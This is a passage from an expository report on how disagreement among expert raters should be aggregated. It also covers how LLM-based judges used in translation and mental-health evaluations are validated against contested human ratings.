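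penalty = −s × log(q) − (1 − s) × log(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest when q equals s. If 60% of annotators call the text offensive, a model does best by predicting 60%, whereas a model trained on majority votes learns only that the text is offensive.

Even a perfect prediction of this kind doesn't show who disagrees or why, and, like an average, it depends on the mix of raters.

### Predicting each rater's grade

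Another approach is to train a model to predict how each rater would grade a reply. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) tried this on 27,665 social media posts, each labeled as hate speech or not, usually by three of 18 annotators. The model had shared layers that learned from all the labels and a separate final layer for each annotator. It predicted all 18 verdicts and took a majority vote.

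This predicted the real majority label slightly better than a model trained on majority labels alone, possibly because majority labels can be inconsistent. The F1 score, which is higher when a model finds more hateful posts and flags fewer harmless ones, was 59.49 compared with 57.32. If two posts contain the same insult but different annotators label them, the majority may label one post hateful and not the other, even though every annotator has been consistent.

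On a second dataset, about emotions in Reddit posts, the separate layers improved the score for only two of six emotions. Many of the 82 annotators had labeled too few posts for the model to learn their habits. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the method did better on four emotions, although the ranges of scores still overlapped.

The model could also predict where people would disagree, which may be the more useful result. The spread of its predicted verdicts matched real disagreement better than standard measures of model uncertainty did, and was much larger when the predicted majority was wrong. A developer could use these predictions to choose which replies to send to a full panel.

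But experts rarely provide that much data. The hate-speech annotators labeled about 4,800 posts each on average, while each psychiatrist graded 360 replies. Grouping raters who tend to agree and modeling each group requires less data per person. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that modeling such groups gave better predictions than either majority labels or a separate model for each annotator, and took less training than the separate models. These groups might correspond to frameworks, but people can also agree because they are equally strict or make the same mistake, so the developer would have to ask the members for their reasons.

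#### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the user of such a model decide whose predicted opinions count. Their system classified online comments as toxic or not, in four steps:

1. A moderator fills twelve seats by describing the jurors, for instance by gender, race and politics.
2. The system picks annotators from the training data who fit the descriptions.
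3. It predicts how toxic each of them would find the comment and averages the predictions.
4. It repeats this with other annotators who fit, and takes the median of the juries' averages.

On a scale from 0 to 4, the predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.61 points on average. A standard model, which makes one prediction for everyone, was off by 0.90. A version given only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals.

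Sixteen moderators of online communities designed juries for the system. These juries were more diverse than the original annotators, with 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors, and using them changed 14% of the classifications. The composition of a panel therefore affects decisions in practice, although we can't tell from the study whether the changed decisions were better.

The system can also search for the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its decision. In the example of models X and Y, a jury of eight F raters and four G raters chooses X. Replacing one F rater with a G rater makes Y win by 3.71 to 3.67. A developer who learned this would probably be less confident about releasing X.

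For value-laden answers, developers could fill the seats by framework instead of demographic group, though no one seems to have tried this. The votes would still be predictions, so the system could count Rater 1 as accepting a new reply to the daughter that Rater 1 had not read and could not object to.

### For and against a single score

Researchers who want to preserve annotators' different views, often called perspectivists, argue that averages and majority votes erase legitimate opinions, especially those of small groups. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite a study of tweets about gangs, in which annotators from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and labeled tweets differently from graduate students. Most annotation platforms would have few such annotators, so the majority would outvote them every time. Jafari and colleagues add that an average can represent a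 set of values that no expert holds and nobody chose.

The complaint about small groups is strong when their members know something that others don't. The complaint that an average matches nobody's values is weaker than it sounds. Suppose F raters give one reply a 5 and G raters give it a 1, the scores are reversed for a second reply, and both groups give a third reply a 3.5. The third has the best average, though nobody thinks it is the best reply. But everyone finds it tolerable, which may be what a chatbot for the general public needs. The same procedure could also reward bland replies that help nobody much, so it matters whether raters give a reply 3.5 because it is sound but not how they would put it, or because it says too little to be wrong.

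Defenders of a single score can answer that the model must give the daughter one reply, and a developer can't release a distribution of grades. Gordon and colleagues agree that no classifier can satisfy everyone and that someone must choose. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that one model could adapt its predictions to different value systems. Researchers working on pluralistic alignment, which tries to make AI systems serve people with differing values, explore similar ideas for chatbots. A chatbot could ask the daughter what matters most to her, or explain both her mother's claim and her own. That would avoid some choices, but adapting to the daughter's values would still favor her over her mother. When a reply might be dangerous, the developer must also decide whether to block it.

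Another objection is that preserving disagreement can protect bad ratings. If Rater 3 overlooks the false legal claim (P1), it would be absurd to record the oversight as a perspective. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They admit that more work is needed to tell sincere beliefs from errors. Repeated labels, one of their grounds for removal, can be sincere. Rater C in the psychiatrists' study had a reason for giving 92% of the replies the same grade on boundaries.

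This objection supports checking ratings before preserving them, for example with the accept-or-reject test, but it doesn't justify averaging the disagreements that remain. Averaging doesn't remove careless ratings and makes them harder to find.

In practice, a single score is harder to manipulate after the fact. A company with ten scores, one for each framework, could advertise only the most flattering one. Perspectivists could address this by having developers commit in advance to publishing all of them.

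### Aggregation as an open policy choice

Jafari and colleagues describe averaging as a policy choice and recommend that developers disclose whose frameworks they used. This offers a possible compromise in which the developer keeps the separate ratings, chooses a rule for combining them and explains the choice. The model can then behave in one way without anyone presenting its behavior as the experts' consensus.

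Several rules seem reasonable for models X and Y:

| Rule | Model X | Model Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two F raters and one G rater | 3.83 | 3.67 | X |
| Equal weight for each framework | 3.50 | 3.75 | Y |
| Lowest average under any framework | 2.50 | 3.50 | Y |
| Pass mark of 3 under every framework | Fails | Passes | Y |

Equal weights can favor one side, depending on how the developer counts frameworks. If G raters split into those who stress autonomy and those who stress privacy, and each group counts as a framework, equal weights would give them two thirds of the total. Judging a reply by its lowest group average protects every group from replies it finds terrible, but lets a small group with an extreme standard decide the result. Perspectivists would still see some views lose under any of these rules, but they would know which ones.

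Publishing a rule also doesn't make it fair. Jafari and colleagues point out that strict rules on disclaimers may prevent overreliance on a chatbot but drive away people who have little access to other help. Publishing the rule doesn't give those people a say in it. The developer also has commercial interests and could try several rules before announcing the one that favors its new model. It should therefore choose the rule before seeing the grades, preferably with people from outside the company, including some who will be affected by the replies.

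Calling aggregation a policy choice can also go too far. The law on who may decide where the mother lives doesn't depend on what the panel thinks, so a developer shouldn't count P1 as correct because a majority of raters voted for it. The developer should choose a rule only for the disagreements that remain after the raters have checked the facts and corrected their oversights.

For those disagreements, as for severity weights, it may be most useful to publish the weight at which the result changes. If the developer reports that X wins when framework F has more than 60% of the weight, readers who favor another mix can draw their own conclusions. If the developer also releases the individual grades, as Aroyo and colleagues did, outsiders can check that figure and try other rules for combining the grades.

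## Automated graders built on contested ratings

Expert raters can read only a small share of what a chatbot writes, and language models now grade most of the rest. These models, which researchers call model judges, can grade thousands of replies in the time an expert needs for a few. Developers use human ratings to train or check these judges, so a rating that hides a disagreement among experts can affect the grades of many other replies.

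Translation researchers have used automatic graders, which they call metrics, for more than twenty years and regularly test them against new human ratings.

### A yearly contest for graders

Like BLEU, the metric chrF compares a translation's wording with a human reference translation, but counts shared characters instead of words. BERTScore and YiSi-1 compare the two texts by meaning, using numerical representations of words. COMET-22 was trained to predict human scores on the direct assessments that WMT collected between 2017 and 2019. The newest metrics prompt a large language model with much the same instructions that human raters receive.

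*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) describes the 2025 edition of WMT's contest for automated graders, which covered 16 language pairs with about 20 translation systems for each. The organizers chose difficult texts and compared the graders' scores with human ratings of the same translations. For 14 of the language pairs, two people scored each translation under ESA, so the organizers could treat one person's scores as if a machine had produced them and measure how well they matched the other's.

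The contest measures performance by system and by segment. By system, a good grader should identify the better of two translation programs, and should be about as sure of the result as the human scores justify. The measure is soft pairwise accuracy:

soft pairwise accuracy = 1 − average |confidence from human scores − confidence from the grader's scores|

If the human scores give 95% confidence that program X beats program Y, and the grader's scores give 60%, the grader gets 0.65 for that pair. At the segment level, the organizers check whether the grader ranks translations of the same passage in the same order as people did, including ties.

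Graders based on large language models were the best at ranking translation systems, but at scoring individual segments they did worse than the much simpler YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and haven't fully explained it. A grader can evidently rank systems well but judge single texts poorly, so a developer who wants to block individual bad replies shouldn't rely on a test of how well a grader ranks chatbots.

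The simpler metrics also compared each translation with a human reference translation. A developer could have an expert write a reference reply to the care-home question, but the expert's framework would shape the advice in it, and the metric would penalize replies that gave different advice.

In a separate task, automated graders had to mark errors, and they still fell well short of people at finding the exact words and judging severity. Other researchers supplied "challenge sets", texts designed to expose the graders' weaknesses, and some graders gave good scores to fluent sentences that had little to do with the original. For 2026, WMT added a task in which graders decide whether a passage contains any error. It removed English to Korean from the contest because it couldn't get human ratings for that pair.

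### Results that depend on the test

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) ranks systems by automatic scores, but WMT's organizers planned to replace it with an official ranking from human raters. The paper warns that its scores may favor systems that generate several translations and use a metric to pick one. A chatbot trained to score well with a model judge has a similar advantage when the same judge grades it.

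The choice of systems can also decide which grader looks best. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, describe the balance in a test with:

β = variance in adequacy / (variance in adequacy + variance in fluency)

If the systems differ greatly in adequacy but little in fluency, β is close to 1. The human ranking and the graders' results then depend mostly on adequacy, so a grader that barely detects awkward style can rank first. Shayegh and Kazemi propose choosing a value for β and weighting the systems to reach it, while keeping the weights as equal as possible.

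Tests of model judges could easily have the same problem. If half the test replies contained a false legal claim like P1 and nearly all gave similar advice, a judge that could identify the false claims would score very well, but the developer would learn almost nothing about how the judge grades advice such as P2.

Without human ratings, an automated grader's results can be impossible to interpret. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to check translations for accuracy, fluency and consistency. In the two language pairs that had both corrected machine translations and translations people wrote from scratch, it gave the corrected ones first place and the ones written from scratch fifteenth place. The corrected versions may be more polished, or the grader may mark down the freer choices people make when working from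 scratch. Kim and colleagues say that only human judgments can tell these explanations apart.

### Scoring an expert like a machine

A grader that matches experts 70% of the time could be excellent or poor, depending on how often experts match one another. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) measured both rates of agreement in the same way. The paper comes mostly from Yandex, where the RATE protocol originated, and follows an earlier comparison of RATE's translators with automatic error detectors.

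Three professional linguists independently marked errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations, two for each of 300 passages. The researchers treated two linguists' annotations as the gold standard, compared the third linguist's with each of them, and averaged the results. They evaluated every machine the same way. They also tested "assessors", native Russian speakers with advanced English but no training in translation.

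| | Overlap with the experts' marks (F1) | Experts' severe errors found | Pairs of translations ranked as the experts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 45.5 | 65.3% | 75.3% |
| Assessors | 42.8 | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| ORBIT, one model | 48.7 | 74.7% | 67.0% |
| ORBIT, three models combined | 52.1 | 82.0% | 69.3% |

The strongest version of ORBIT, the researchers' own grader, matched the experts' marks better than another expert did, at about a twentieth of the cost. But it was worse than that expert at deciding which of two translations had the better error score. Whether a developer concluded that the machine could replace the expert would therefore depend on whether they looked only at the marks or only at the rankings.

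The results probably overstate ORBIT's performance a little, because the researchers chose its design partly by how well it did on these same translations. However, several of the design choices also worked on five other language pairs.

The quality of the examples in ORBIT's instructions mattered more than their number. ORBIT marked better when given examples that several experts had annotated together and agreed on. With examples from WMT's ordinary annotations, it did worse than with none, with an average F1 of 37.0 instead of 39.3. Using agreed examples makes sense for translation errors, but it would be riskier for P2, because they would steer the judge towards whichever view had prevailed in the experts' discussion.

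### Matching the average, or one framework

An automated judge can agree with expert raters more closely than they agree with one another and still apply a standard that none of them holds. The three raters gave the care-home reply (Reply A) acceptability scores of 45, 30 and 80, which differ from one another by an average of 33 points. A judge trained to predict the raters' average would give it 52, which differs from their scores by an average of 19 points, so by this measure the judge would look more reliable than the experts.

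The invented Reply B, which tells the daughter to respect her mother's wish, got 85, 60 and 40 from the three raters. The judge would give it 62, 10 points more than Reply A. Raters 1 and 2 scored it 40 and 30 points above Reply A, while Rater 3 scored it 40 points below. None of the raters put the two replies as close together as the judge would, and a user or developer could not tell from the judge's score that the advice is disputed.

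A judge can also learn only one framework when its raters use several. Suppose two raters with framework F and one with framework G label 100 replies as acceptable or not. All three agree on 70 replies, and on the other 30 the F raters outvote the G rater. A judge trained on the majority labels could match all 100 of them, and the developer would report perfect accuracy even though the judge matched the G rater on only 70. The judge would also be no less confident about the 30 disputed replies, because the majority labels don't show that the G rater disagreed.

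### When more than one rating is defensible

Sometimes a rater finds two ratings of the same answer reasonable, but most rating tasks make the rater pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this can lead developers to choose the wrong LLM judge.

Under their alternative, a rater selects a "response set" of every answer that could reasonably apply. For the question "Is this reply acceptable?", the set could be "yes", "no" or both. In an invented example, raters consider 50 replies clearly acceptable, 20 clearly unacceptable and 30 defensible either way. When they have to choose one answer, they call those 30 acceptable too.

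- Judge K sees all 100 replies exactly as the raters do, but calls the 30 open cases unacceptable when it has to choose.
- Judge L thinks the 30 open cases are clearly acceptable, and also accepts 10 of the 20 clearly unacceptable replies.

The developer wants to block every reply that someone could reasonably call unacceptable.

| | Judge K | Judge L |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the raters' single labels | 70% | 90% |
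| Blocks and passes the same replies as the raters' response sets would | 100% | 60% |

Judge L scores better against the single labels, although it would pass 40 replies that the developer wants to block. Judge K scores worse only because it settles open cases differently from the raters.

Guerdan and colleagues found a similar reversal when eight real models judged whether online comments were toxic. When the researchers compared the models with people's single labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small came seventh. When they used response sets instead, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions to allow or remove comments were 30% less consistent with people's. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, the usual method chose judges that performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

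An important limitation is that the original raters gave only single labels, so the researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted both answers, and they tried a range of values. The toxicity case therefore shows how far a ranking can move, but not that Mistral Small was the best judge. When the researchers assumed that people seldom accepted both answers, the best single-label measure did almost as well as theirs.

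The researchers did not need that assumption for the models' own response sets, because they could ask the models for them. On one fluency task, a model that chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model. Models clearly differ in how they settle open cases, so they are unlikely to all settle them as people do.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option where possible, and otherwise asking raters for response sets. A developer who has only old single labels can have raters give both a single label and a response set for about 100 items, then use these to estimate response sets for the rest. Raters may take longer to give response sets, and the method doesn't cover scores on a continuous scale.

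For value-laden answers, response sets would also show what kind of disagreement the raters have. Forced single labels could split evenly whether every rater considers P2 defensible either way or half consider it right and half consider it wrong. With response sets, each rater would select both "yes" and "no" in the first case and only one of them in the second. But response sets don't remove the disagreement between Rater 1, who might select only "no", and Rater 3, who might select only "yes", so a judge still can't match them both with one verdict.

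### Model judges in mental health

In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared model judges with 100 mental health professionals, a much larger panel than the three psychiatrists. They collected four answers to each of 100 real questions from an online counseling forum, one each from GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a human therapist. Five of the professionals rated each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

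The professionals agreed well, with an average alpha of 0.72 to 0.83 on the five scaled criteria. This may be partly because the answers differed so much. Llama's answers averaged 4.29 out of 5 for overall quality and the therapists' only 2.60, whereas most of the psychiatrists' averages were close together.

The researchers then gave the same answers and criteria to several language models. Most scored the answers higher than the professionals had, especially for factual consistency, where they often gave chatbots perfect or nearly perfect marks. All of them gave every source the lowest possible toxicity score, even where professionals had flagged harmful language. When the researchers asked the models to identify problematic sentences, most found none of the toxic or factually wrong sentences that at least two professionals had flagged.

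Two out of five is a minority, so some of those sentences may have been contested. A judge that had learned to follow the majority might ignore them. But if two professionals think a sentence could harm a patient, a safety test should at least flag it.

Li and colleagues also report that the judges ranked the sources differently from the professionals, with GPT-5 as an exception. In their most prominent example, the judges ranked Gemini above GPT-4 for overall quality and the professionals ranked it below. This is weak evidence because the professionals' averages were almost the same, at 3.26 for Gemini and 3.28 for GPT-4. The inflated scores and missed sentences are better reasons for concern.

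Narrower questions seem to help. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026), two people answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of 64 replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, then discussed their differences until they agreed on one set of answers. Their kappa before the discussion was 0.80. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.75 against the agreed answers, and a majority vote of three models reached 0.74. VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test, also uses a model judge with a detailed rubric.

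The vote's kappa was 0.97 on whether a reply failed to recommend professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it encouraged or elaborated on a delusion. Judging whether a reply elaborates on a delusion takes more interpretation than finding a recommendation in the text.

Neither rater had clinical training, though clinicians had helped to write the questions. One question treats any challenge to a user's delusion as unsafe, but Reese and colleagues cite guidelines that encourage clinicians to help patients re-evaluate their beliefs. A clinician might reasonably want a chatbot to challenge a delusion gently, and a judge that matched the agreed answers perfectly would mark that reply as unsafe.

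### When two models agree

*WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) tested 22 models on 47 questions about women's health. Clinicians wrote reference answers, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3,100 replies on 23 criteria, and GPT-5.4 scored them separately as a check.

| What the judges had to agree on | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Order of the models | Rank correlation 0.916 |
| Whether a reply was correct, partially correct or incorrect | Kappa 0.238 (51.6% raw agreement) |
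| Whether a reply followed instructions | Kappa 0.641 (85.7%) |
| Equity, such as allowing for a patient's access to care | Kappa 0.153 (91.7%) |

As in the translation contest, ranking systems was easier than judging single texts. The models' average scores ranged from 35.2% to 72.1%, so two judges with quite different standards could still have ranked most of them similarly. The judges gave the same verdict on only about half of the individual replies.

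Maurya and colleagues suspect that kappa for equity was low despite high raw agreement because one verdict was much more common than the other. Most replies avoided biased language, and few considered patients' social circumstances, so the judges could agree often but little more than they would by chance.

Even a kappa of 1 wouldn't have shown that the judges were right. Language models learn from much of the same text and may miss the same problems, as the judges in CounselBench seem to have done when they all gave the lowest toxicity scores. The two judges in WHBench were also being graded, and ranked second and third behind another Claude model. They didn't see the names of the models they graded, but they might still have favored a familiar style. Reese and colleagues avoided this problem by using judges that hadn't written any of the replies. Checking whether WHBench's judges were right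 would require clinicians to score at least a sample of the replies.

### Testing a judge against each framework

The translation contest and the comparison with a third expert suggest a test for judges of value-laden answers, though no one seems to have tried it in this form:

1. Recruit several raters from each framework and have them grade new replies that the judge hasn't seen. Some replies should differ mainly in their facts and others mainly in their advice.
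2. Set one rater aside and measure how often that rater puts two replies in the same order as the other raters with the same framework. Repeat this for every rater.
3. Compare the judge with the same raters in the same way.
4. Report the results for each framework separately.

For care-home questions, the results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Pairs of replies in the same order | A rater with the same framework | The judge |
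|---|---|---|
| Facts, all raters | 90% | 91% |
| Advice, raters who put autonomy first | 82% | 58% |
| Advice, raters who put family duty first | 80% | 55% |
| Advice, raters who put the carer's health first | 81% | 80% |

This judge could replace a person for checking facts, but on advice it has learned to grade like Rater 3. The developer could easily miss this by pooling the frameworks. The judge's agreement with the raters on advice averages 64%, so if two raters picked at random from the whole panel agreed 62% of the time, the judge would look as good as a human expert.

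The developer could then describe each framework in the judge's instructions and ask for a separate grade under each, or train a model to predict each rater's grades. Either version would need the same test, because a judge that can state the case for family duty may still grade differently from people who believe in it.

Human agreement is a useful benchmark for an automated judge only if it is reasonably high. If raters who put autonomy first agreed with one another just 55% of the time, a judge could match that rate without learning much. Such low agreement would probably mean that the raters had misread the replies or didn't share a framework.

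WMT's challenge sets would also be worth copying. Raters from each framework could write replies they expect the judge to misgrade, such as one that politely talks the daughter out of asking what her mother wants. People who hold a framework are probably best at spotting a reply that violates it without using the obvious words.
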